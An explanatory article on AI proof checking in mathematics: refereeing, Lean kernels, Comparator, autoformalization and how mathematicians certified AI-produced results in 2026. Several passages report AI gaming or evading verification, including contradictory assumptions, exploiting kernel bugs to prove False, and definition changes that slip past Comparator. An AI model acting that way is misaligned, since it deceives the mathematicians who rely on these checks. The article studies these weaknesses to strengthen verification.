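# AI proof checking and the future of expert oversight in mathematics

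## What do referees do, and which tools now share the work?

A mathematical proof is a written argument that leads from accepted facts to a new conclusion, and mathematicians have traditionally judged proofs by reading them. In AI proof checking, computers do part of that reading. Some programs verify proofs mechanically once someone has put them into a formal language. Language models such as ChatGPT can read an ordinary paper and point out apparent mistakes. Both practices spread quickly in 2026, when AI systems were also producing research mathematics in bulk. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, describes a single release of 722 papers by OpenAI that October, around 45% of them with some formal code attached.

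Expert oversight of mathematics is the ability of qualified people to judge whether a result is correct, what it means and whether it matters. How the new tools affect that ability depends a good deal on how experts judged results before computers played much part.

### How referees check a paper

When a journal receives a paper, it asks an expert in the field, the referee, to judge it, usually without pay. Researchers have seldom studied what referees then do. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight publishing staff, and on about a hundred referee reports.

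Referees judge whether the proofs are correct and whether the results are new and important enough to publish. They also comment on the writing, often asking for missing steps and sometimes for fewer steps. The most prestigious journals assess importance and correctness separately. Their editors first collect "quick opinions" on a paper's importance, a practice Greiffenhagen covers in a separate article, and look for someone to check correctness only if the opinions are good. The opinions often come from famous mathematicians and the checking from younger ones, who have more energy to read the whole paper.

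The editors estimated that checking a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, but one called 50 hours "not unusual" and another remembered spending about six weeks on nothing else. Because checking takes so much effort, most journals settle for one referee. One editor guessed that for some papers, perhaps five people in the world could read through all the details.

Referees rarely check a paper line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument, pick out the steps they would not know how to do themselves, and concentrate on those. One editor opens a 70-page paper at page 37 because earlier attempts at the problem have shown where the difficulty has to be. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper closely, found it excellent, and "simply believed" the second part. Referees also pay attention to results that seem too strong for their methods and to passages where the level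 of detail suddenly drops.

Referees seldom find fatal errors. More often they meet a step they cannot follow and ask the author to fill the gap, which the author can usually do. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he emailed Wiles question after question. Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof.

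These accounts come mostly from editors and lean towards highly ranked journals, where many of the editors thought refereeing was more careful than elsewhere. The typical paper may well get less attention. None of the editors took publication as a guarantee of correctness. They held the author responsible for it and expected the referee to be reasonably convinced, which one editor said adds "a bit of certainty".

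Mathematicians become more confident in a result later, as more people build on it without running into trouble. They tend to discover mistakes when they try to apply the theorem or prove it another way, so a mistake in a paper that nobody reads can go unnoticed indefinitely. *From Trust to Verification*, a Simons Foundation article, describes the remaining difficulty as a "trust bottleneck", in which no researcher can check every result that new work depends on, so people rely on authors they know and journals they trust.

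### Formal checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people write statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step mechanically. Several exist. Lean, first released in 2013, is the one that research mathematicians and AI companies mostly use in 2026. A complete theorem in Lean can fit on two lines, as in this example adapted from Lean's textbook, *Functional Programming in Lean*:

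```
theorem onePlusOneIsTwo : 1 + 1 = 2 :=
  rfl
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and, after the colon, its statement, 1 + 1 = 2. The second line is the proof. The word `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself, and it works here because 1 + 1 computes to 2, so both sides of the equation are the same number. The kernel, a small core program, makes the final check that a proof really proves its statement. It accepts this one, so the user sees no error. If you change the 2 to 15, Lean reports a type mismatch, because `rfl` can only prove an equation whose two sides agree. The error means only that the proof failed, and with a harder theorem the statement might still be true.

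Serious proofs run to thousands of lines, and hardly anyone writes out every detailed step. Authors instead use tactics, small programs that build those steps. According to Lean's *Language Reference*, the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a bug in a tactic cannot let a false proof through. For the same reason, the check works equally well whether a careful professor or an unreliable language model wrote the proof.

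This depends heavily on the kernel. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's developers began to ship four additional kernels for rechecking proofs after AI agents helped uncover bugs in Lean's kernel during 2026. Breitner (2026), who created one of the additional kernels, reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No kernel can check whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. That property, called statement faithfulness, still needs other evidence, usually from a person who reads the statement.

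Users of Lean also build on earlier results, which are collected in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says Mathlib has over two million lines and covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate study and some research topics. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in the talk *Lean*, counted more than 270,000 theorems and 750 contributors. Human experts review what goes into Mathlib, and Xena's post treats it as trustworthy for that reason.

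For a long time, translation was the obstacle to checking proofs by computer. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* explains that putting a written proof into formal language by hand can take months or years, because every term and reference needs an exact definition. Papers written for people leave out whatever the author considers routine. Autoformalization uses AI to do the translation. The start-up Math, Inc. gave its system Gauss only a paper by Maryna Viazovska and colleagues on the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean code, which has since passed verification.

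Individual mathematicians can now do this too. Taylor, who had limited programming experience and about ten hours of Lean classes, started in February 2026 and had two joint papers in Lean within a month. The code was very poor at first but had improved dramatically by November, by which time more than a dozen colleagues had verified papers of their own. Taylor found the ten hours enough to confirm that the formal versions were right, though this is one researcher's experience with familiar papers. Taylor uses automatic formalization mainly to check quickly whether something is correct, and thinks that formalizing a theorem by hand, to Mathlib's standard, gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it.

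### AI reviews

In an AI review, a language model reads the paper as its author wrote it, without translation into a formal language, and lists possible errors, much as a colleague might. Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them online, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes.

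An AI review of a paper is an opinion. The model can miss a real error or object to a sound step, so a clean report doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct. AI review is easy to confuse with autoformalization because the same model may do both. A kernel checks an autoformalized proof and rejects any step that does not follow, whereas a person has to decide whether to believe a review. AI review is attractive because it works on any paper that a model can read, including those nobody has formalized.

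A formal check also doesn't establish whether a result is important. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University who has edited a journal, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Before language models could write Lean well, formally checking new research was a major undertaking. The best-known case began in December 2020 with Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, one of the most respected mathematicians in the world. He and Dustin Clausen were developing "condensed mathematics", which replaces the standard notion of a topological space (the general setting in which mathematicians talk about nearness and continuity) with a new one. Their plan depended on a theorem showing that real functional analysis, a large area of mathematics, would still work under the new definition.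 Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* recounts that Scholze found the proof in a single week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head, and was not certain of it.

His public request, Scholze (2020), *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, gives reasons that also show how ordinary refereeing can fail. He wrote that "being 99.9% sure is not enough" for a theorem this basic. He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world were working through condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew, none had gone through this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem as a black box, so later use might not expose a mistake. He did not trust his own standing either, because his earlier proof of another conjecture had satisfied some top mathematicians before it turned out to contain a fatal error.

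Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, led the work. He cut the proof into pieces and posted them on a discussion board, where volunteers took the ones that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, spent a week on a single lemma, an intermediate step. Scholze answered questions throughout. By 29 May 2021, less than six months after the request, about a dozen people had formalized the part that worried him most. The full theorem took until 14 July 2022. *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, 2022) credits Commelin, Adam Topaz and 16 other formalizers. The finished code was about 91,000 lines long.

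Scholze learned that his proof was right, apart from minor corrections. He also changed his mind about Lean, telling Quanta Magazine that he now saw "no real obstruction" to formalizing whatever one wanted in it, although he still preferred to work out proofs in his head. But the method took too much labour to check a whole literature, since this one theorem had occupied eighteen people for a year and a half. By contrast, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote in 11 days.

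### Four parts of expert oversight

Formal checks that take little effort make it possible to be sure of a theorem without understanding it. De Moura noted in his talk that the team working on Scholze's proof verified and even simplified it without fully understanding it. That did little harm because Scholze could explain the proof, but an AI-written proof may have no author who can. Avigad and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The accompanying Lean proof seems to leave little doubt that the result is correct, but they call the written version "mostly incomprehensible".

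So a count of verified theorems is a poor measure of expert oversight, which has four parts:

- how much work gets checked
- how strong the check is
- how well experts understand what was checked
- how many people are able to check

The strength of a check ranges from a referee's sense that an argument is plausible to acceptance by several independent proof-checking kernels. Understanding is harder to define, but an expert who understands a proof can explain why it works and adapt the idea to a related problem. The number of people able to check proofs could fall because experts get out of practice or because students never learn how.

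As the amount and strength of checking rise, oversight expands if understanding and the number of able people at least hold steady, and hollows out if both fall. Results could also be mixed, and may differ between fields such as number theory and geometry. For some years the two outcomes could look much the same from outside, since either would bring a growing stock of verified theorems. The difference should appear in what mathematicians do with those theorems afterwards. Later users have always caught many of the mistakes that referees missed, because they knew the subject well enough to notice that something did not fit.

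## What does a passed Lean check establish?

People increasingly defend a new theorem by saying that it "was checked in Lean". In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, set out what has to be true for such a check to establish that the theorem is correct. He thinks Lean code is good evidence, but if an AI wrote it, someone has to answer four questions first. Some people think any paper that comes with Lean code must be right, while others point to bugs in Lean and AI models' habit of gaming their tests, and conclude that the code is very weak evidence.

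| Question | What software can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the written one? | An AI reviewer can give an opinion | Read the statement and the definitions behind it |
| Does the code compile? | Lean compiles it | Find a powerful enough machine and run unfamiliar code safely |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A tool called Comparator checks the proof against a reference statement | Approve the reference statement and the permitted axioms |
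| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Other kernels recheck it | Keep those kernels up to date and decide how many are enough |

### Does the formal statement match the written one?

Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof, and a false statement compiles perfectly well as long as nobody tries to prove it. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This is a lightly adapted version of his code:

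```
def FLT : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is therefore false, though it resembles Fermat's claim. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0, which is true. Adding the condition that a, b and c are greater than 0 would fix the statement.

Someone would probably notice this mistake, because anyone who tried to prove the false statement would fail. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the author had typed `n < 0` instead of `n ≥ 3`. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. Rute (2025), writing on Lean's discussion forum, mentioned contradictory assumptions like these as a simple way for an AI to make a proof look believable when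 it isn't, and added that such tricks had been rare so far.

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore tell mathematicians to learn to read Lean even though AI can now write it. Reading the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a minute or so. But most research theorems use terms that need their own definitions, which rest on further definitions. The reader has to follow these back to Mathlib, where human experts have already reviewed the definitions. Buzzard gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. A formal version proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state the problem, because Mathlib still lacked some of the necessary concepts.

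Mathlib covers some fields much less than others. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko et al., 2026) reports that a search of Mathlib's roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas found 13 about numerical analysis, the study of how computers calculate approximately. Anyone who formalizes a paper in that field will have to write many definitions that no Mathlib reviewer has seen.

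The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and all finite groups are built from the finite simple groups. According to the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several known families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in October 2026. According to Fountoulakis and colleagues, AI agents directed by mathematicians and engineers produced the proof in 24 days, and it is about 43.1 million lines long.

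The final statement of that theorem is only a few lines long, but its file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write. Buzzard estimates that the definitions that matter take up around 5,600 lines. In one way this is a success for formal checking, since a person who trusts the kernel can read those 5,600 lines and ignore the other 43 million. But Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups.

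He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This sounds circular but makes some sense. If an AI had mistakenly defined the Monster, the largest sporadic group, as some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and nobody could have proved it. The argument is weaker against a definition that is too broad. If a faulty definition happened to cover many groups at once, the theorem would become easier, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

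Sometimes the theorem checked in Lean isn't the paper's main theorem. Buzzard reports that of 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, around 38, or about one in eight, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive. He also stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem, and he has the impression that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete.

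The figure of 290 doesn't quite fit with Buzzard's other figure, that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. He doesn't explain the gap, but one figure refers to papers and the other to theorems, so they may count different things. If you subtract the 38 from either total, between 35% and 40% of the 722 papers have Lean code that at least states the main result. For many of those, nobody had yet systematically worked through the remaining questions, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

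The same problem appeared at a much smaller scale when the website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's four questions to its own 26 Lean files. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six different kernels accepted every file, while thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. This is a small site checking its own work, but the result is what you would expect, since kernels check the formal proofs and not the English descriptions of them.

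### Does the code compile?

To compile a Lean project, the computer works through every file, builds the full proofs and passes them to the kernel. This is routine for an ordinary project, but the hardware needed to compile the largest AI-written proofs is an obstacle.

When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. He first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because unfamiliar AI-written code could in theory delete all his files. Then he tried to compile it and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, so the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

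So one of the best-known Lean experts in the world could check this proof only by borrowing a computer from the company that had produced the proof. There's no suggestion that the loan affected the result, and universities do own machines of that size. But a referee working from home couldn't run the check, and the projects keep growing. De Moura mentions a formal proof of more than 50 million lines for the General Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory, as well as proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. He says the current way of rechecking proofs with other kernels does not scale to projects this large.

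Lean also changes, so code that compiles in one version may not compile in a later one. Artificial Wasteland reports that two of its 26 files stopped compiling under what was then the newest release of Lean. A claim that code compiles is therefore useful only if it gives the exact versions of the code and of Lean.

### Does the code prove that statement?

A file can compile without proving what it appears to prove. The easiest way is to write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof that is convenient while work is in progress. Lean prints a warning but still compiles the file. Another way is to add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Rute can imagine doing this when a proof relies on an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but thinks every extra axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust. Lean also lets authors write programs that change how it processes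 a file, so a reader could see a familiar theorem while Lean checks something else.

Comparator deals with all of these at once. Somebody first writes a short "challenge" file, which contains the statement with `sorry` where the proof would go. For Fermat's Last Theorem, it could look like this, after a line that imports Mathlib:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 3 ≤ n) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := sorry
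```

A separate "solution" file must contain a theorem of the same name with a real proof. Lean's *Comparator* then checks that the two statements are identical, that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list, and that the kernel accepts it. Comparator's sample settings permit Lean's three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use without hesitation. Users can also turn on nanoda, an independent kernel, for a further check.

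A person can judge a 13-million-line proof by reading a few lines, provided they trust the source of every definition in those lines. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that source is Mathlib. A challenge file for the classification of finite simple groups would be nearly as short, but its reader would also have to check the 5,600 lines of definitions it depends on.

Comparator is also more reliable than the display in an ordinary Lean editor. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) includes a screenshot of Lean's blue checkmarks beside an obviously nonsensical proof of the theorem. Ilunga, who works for the security company Trail of Bits, found the bug responsible while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts parts of a text, and Lean's developers have since patched it. De Moura's newer command, `lake check`,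 exports a proof and rechecks it in a sandbox, using the official kernel without the software that normally surrounds it. In its strictest mode, it also runs a version of the kernel that stops with an error if something corrupts its memory.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from an AI. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel did so only because it had a bug.

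Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Accepting such a proof is the worst error a kernel can make, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Anyone can then use the same trick to prove the Riemann hypothesis, its negation, or that 1 equals 2.

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested definitions. Lean users define new kinds of object by listing the ways to build them. A definition is nested if, for example, it describes a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts nested definitions into a simpler form before checking them. If a definition carried an extra piece of information that nothing else used, the conversion dropped it and the kernel never checked it. Someone could hide a meaningless expression there and use it to prove a contradiction. Ordinary Lean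 code could not trigger the bug, because another part of Lean catches the bad expression first. Only a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel could trigger it.

Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Some people suggested restricting which programs can access the kernel directly. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can bypass the rest of Lean in other ways, and the kernel must be able to reject bad definitions on its own.

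More worryingly, Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language so that a mistake in one kernel would be unlikely to appear in the other. Nanoda's bug was unrelated to the official kernel's, but the expression in Kumar's file happened to be of a kind that both kernels wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it had been fixed a week earlier, but the file was checked with a version from before the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

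De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because it took two different bugs to fool both kernels, but that users need current versions. Evidence from the following days supports him. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system that specialises in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in the official kernel. It found several, and the independent kernel, nanoda, caught every one. Still, two kernels give less protection against an AI that can search for a proof that exploits bugs in both than against honest mistakes.

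So far nobody seems to have met that danger in real use. Writing in December, Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to, and described the apparent examples as publicity stunts. But AI had become faster at finding such bugs, and Breitner thought the real fix was a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false statement.

Mario Carneiro had been working for years towards a Lean kernel that was proven correct. His *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a kernel written in Lean itself and proves parts of it correct, and that work had already exposed one serious bug. But the full proof was unfinished in the summer of 2026, and his kernel had the same bug in its treatment of nested definitions as the official kernel, from which that treatment was copied. At the end of July Breitner started a different approach, in which the checker would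 justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. It turned out to be too slow, but the attempt led to con-leche, which AI models wrote under his close supervision. De Moura calls it the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and proven consistent.

"Consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. `False` has no such interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it unless set theory itself contains a contradiction, which few mathematicians worry about. Two other assumptions deserve more attention. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle undermine the guarantee. The proof also doesn't cover the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program.

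To guard against errors in that software, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. For both to accept an invalid proof, it would probably have to exploit matching faults in two unrelated sets of software. The extra check takes little time for a library of normal size, since con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. Any user can now run these kernels alongside the others with a single command. A public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, tests each checker on a collection of valid and invalid proofs and ranks it first by how few invalid ones it accepts. By December it listed 36 checkers.

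Of the four questions, mathematicians now have the strongest protection on kernel bugs, which attract attention because they sound as though they could undermine every proof at once. The checking is almost entirely automatic, but none of the 36 checkers detects a mistake in a definition.

### Formal proofs and the papers beside them

A project that passes all four tests has produced a true theorem with a formal proof. Lean has not checked the paper that usually comes with the proof, though people naturally assume it has.

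A Lean check can establish that a theorem is correct without establishing that the written proof published with it is correct. OpenAI published a written proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time, together with Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) counts the theorem, in a version where an outside force acts on the fluid, among the major results that now have a formal proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) agrees that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but argues that the code provides no guarantee for the written proof.

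They start with a school-level example: the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty factorisation fails at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so the theorem had a formal proof even though the English argument was still wrong.

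They found two places where the Lean code departs from the text of OpenAI's paper. One is an estimate in Lemma 8.6, which deals with recovering a function from its rate of change in one direction. The paper says that controlling the first m + 4 derivatives of the input is enough to control the recovered function and its first m derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5, so Lean has checked a weaker estimate than the one in print. Both arguments break the function into waves and add up a bound for each. The paper's bounds shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which is enough to keep the total finite in two dimensions. The Lean version makes them shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

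The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on the size of a velocity, whereas the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that velocity varies in space, and neither bound follows easily from the other. The arguments also differ at a point where the written proof cites a published theorem, while the Lean proof takes another route that needs only a simpler fact.

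Bastounis and colleagues do not say that either printed estimate is false, and they explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The Lean code proves the theorem without using either estimate, so the theorem doesn't depend on them.

They think such mismatches are almost inevitable given how people use autoformalization. The AI revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it as a proof of the given statement, and nothing in that process rewards staying close to the original argument. If the original contains an error, the AI can succeed only by finding a different proof. Translating the finished Lean code back into English would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to check that the new text matches both the code and the original paper.

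They also argue on theoretical grounds that no AI could translate mathematical text faithfully in every case. A faithful translator has to resolve ambiguities, and they prove that doing so in general is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can solve. This doesn't rule out faithful translation of ordinary papers, because the result concerns the worst text anyone could write, and mathematicians resolve the ambiguities in ordinary papers all the time.

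The same study suggests that AI can help. ChatGPT explained each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in just over three minutes. The prompts were leading, since each named the passage that looked suspicious and asked for discrepancies. Bastounis and colleagues also describe their own manual checking as highly time-consuming. But an AI that lists places where a paper and its formal proof differ would at least show a referee where to look.

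They advise giving such papers the same peer review as any other, which seems right. Normally, a referee who finds a gap in a paper has to worry that the theorem may fail. Here the theorem is safe, and the referee has to judge whether the text explains it properly. Individual steps still matter, because another mathematician may use the four-derivative estimate on a different problem, believing that Lean has checked it.

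Mathematicians used to earn credit for a theorem by explaining its proof, but some now use Lean to claim a theorem before writing an explanation others can follow. In September, the long-running theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that researchers publishing on Navier–Stokes were using Lean as a kind of time-stamp in this way. One mathematician, Buckmaster, held back a result because it did not yet have a Lean proof.

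### Checking statements at scale

Reading formal statements carefully was manageable when there were few of them. Fountoulakis and colleagues found that the number of new GitHub repositories mentioning Lean 4 or Mathlib rose from about sixty a month in early 2024 to almost three thousand in September 2026. In a 2025 discussion on Lean's forum, Rute expected human review to become the bottleneck (Rute and Josephson, 2025). Josephson, whose group was preparing to formalize scientific results, expected the problem to be worse in the sciences because work there needs many definitions that Mathlib does not have.

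One response is a public registry called Palomar. The mathematician Terence Tao, who sits on its advisory board, announced in August that it was open for submissions and compared it, very roughly, to a preprint server for Lean proofs (Tao, 2026, *Palomar*). Each submission contains a short challenge file, a proof and a plain-language description of the result. Palomar runs Comparator on the challenge file and proof. A language model is then used to check whether the description appears to match the formal statement.

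The language model's review could differ between runs, but comparing a paragraph with a short formal statement is a much smaller job than finding an error in a hundred-page proof. Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* also publishes the exact statement, the libraries it uses and the reviewer's comments, so that people can disagree with the verdict. Tao emphasises that the two checks together fall well short of human peer review, and strongly recommends that a person look over each submission.

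Palomar compares the formal statement with the submitter's description, which isn't necessarily the main theorem of a paper. A submission for the paper on Lech's conjecture could pass with an honest description of Corollary 5.4. Readers would then know what Lean had proved, a clear improvement on publishing the code without comment, but they would still have to notice that the paper claims more.

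Other projects automate parts of the comparison. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, combines an axiom check with a score for how well the formal and informal statements agree and a search for counterexamples. Such a search should quickly find the zeros that disprove Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It would help less with a statement that is true but too easy. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, instead carries a warning that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals.

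Tau Ceti, the library behind Axiom's statement of the classification, hands even more of the work to AI. AI systems write and review its code, while humans write the rubrics for the AI reviewers and control the roadmaps, which set out what the library should contain. According to Tau Ceti, every change must also pass automatic checks, including an audit of its axioms. By October the library had more than 3 million lines and had overtaken Mathlib, which human reviewers took years to build. But an expert's approval of a rubric is little evidence that any one definition is correct. Buzzard trusts Tau Ceti less than Mathlib and thinks that without human checking, nobody can be sure its version of the classification is correct.

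A person or an AI could also deliberately make a subtle change to a definition deep inside a library. A famous theorem could then become much easier to prove while its wording in the challenge file stayed the same. Comparator would not detect the change, because the challenge and the solution would both use the altered definition. The kernels would accept the proof because it would be valid, but it would prove a different statement from the one intended. Sonny built small files of this type in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, including one that counts 1 as a prime number. Only a person reading the definitions could catch them.

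One defence against wrong definitions is to prove familiar facts about each new one, for example that 2 is prime and 1 is not. This catches crude mistakes, but someone who knew which facts would be tested could write a wrong definition that satisfies them. Heavy use is probably a better defence. Mathematicians have built so much on Mathlib's basic definitions that a bad one would soon make some well-known theorem impossible to prove. A new definition that an AI wrote for a single project hasn't been tested in this way.

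Avigad and colleagues, seven Lean experts including Buzzard, are sympathetic to the idea of formalizing all of mathematics. But they worry about the recent push to do it as fast as possible, which they think is more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources. A wrong definition could cause such damage, because every later theorem that uses it would inherit the mistake and still pass the check.

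## How have experts certified AI-produced results so far?

In 2026, mathematicians accepted some AI-produced results because enough experts had read the proof, and others because the answer was easy to check once found. They accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because proof-checking programs had accepted it. At that point nobody could explain the whole proof, including the mathematician who had released it.

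### Reading the proof or checking the answer

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a carefully chosen grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Most journals use one referee, so this proof had unusually many readers, but they checked it as experts always have, by reading the argument, and could then explain it to other people.

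In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, as the Chinese journalists 戴 and 张 (2026) recall in *黎曼猜想被证明了？*. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

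To refute the Jacobian conjecture, you write down a map, calculate its determinant and show that two different points land in the same place, so the map has no inverse. A computer algebra program can help with the calculation. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the example was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Mathematicians therefore did not have to trust Claude, Lean or Alpöge. Few important results can be checked this way, because most theorems cover infinitely many cases and no single example can establish them.

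### OpenAI's October release

Finding nine careful readers for every paper would be hard for a release like OpenAI's on 6 October, which contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montréal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that, according to OpenAI, the models worked for an average of three hours on each result. He adds that every paper lists its author simply as "OpenAI". It troubled him that people treated the problems as solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians could verify anything.

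OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers the day after their release because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). That is a tiny share, but it only counts errors found within a day. Buzzard estimates that around 400 of the papers had no Lean code, so somebody still has to read those proofs.

Few people seem eager to certify the results. The set theorist Asaf Karagila, whose *Blog posts from 2026* (2026) follow the release from its first days, wrote in mid-November that most people he had talked to were in no particular rush to read the papers, and that some were debating whether mathematicians needed to decipher them at all. He had promised a bottle of whisky to whoever settled one of the problems, whether set theory's Partition Principle implies the axiom of choice. OpenAI announced that it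 does not. Karagila refused to send the whisky and said he had no intention of reading the Lean proof.

Huiberts (2026) gives reasons for this reluctance in *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and to credit earlier ideas. By her account, OpenAI did neither, spread its 372 results over 719 files (the number left after the three withdrawals), and promised code that was missing. She would reject the papers as they stand. She also thinks experts would soon have found similar results anyway, and says some ChatGPT users already had and were writing them up properly when OpenAI published first.

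These complaints are about exposition and credit more than truth, and a badly written paper can still contain a useful idea. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof starts with a result on "Stepanov determinants" that OpenAI announced on the same 6 October. So at least one of that day's results proved useful within six weeks.

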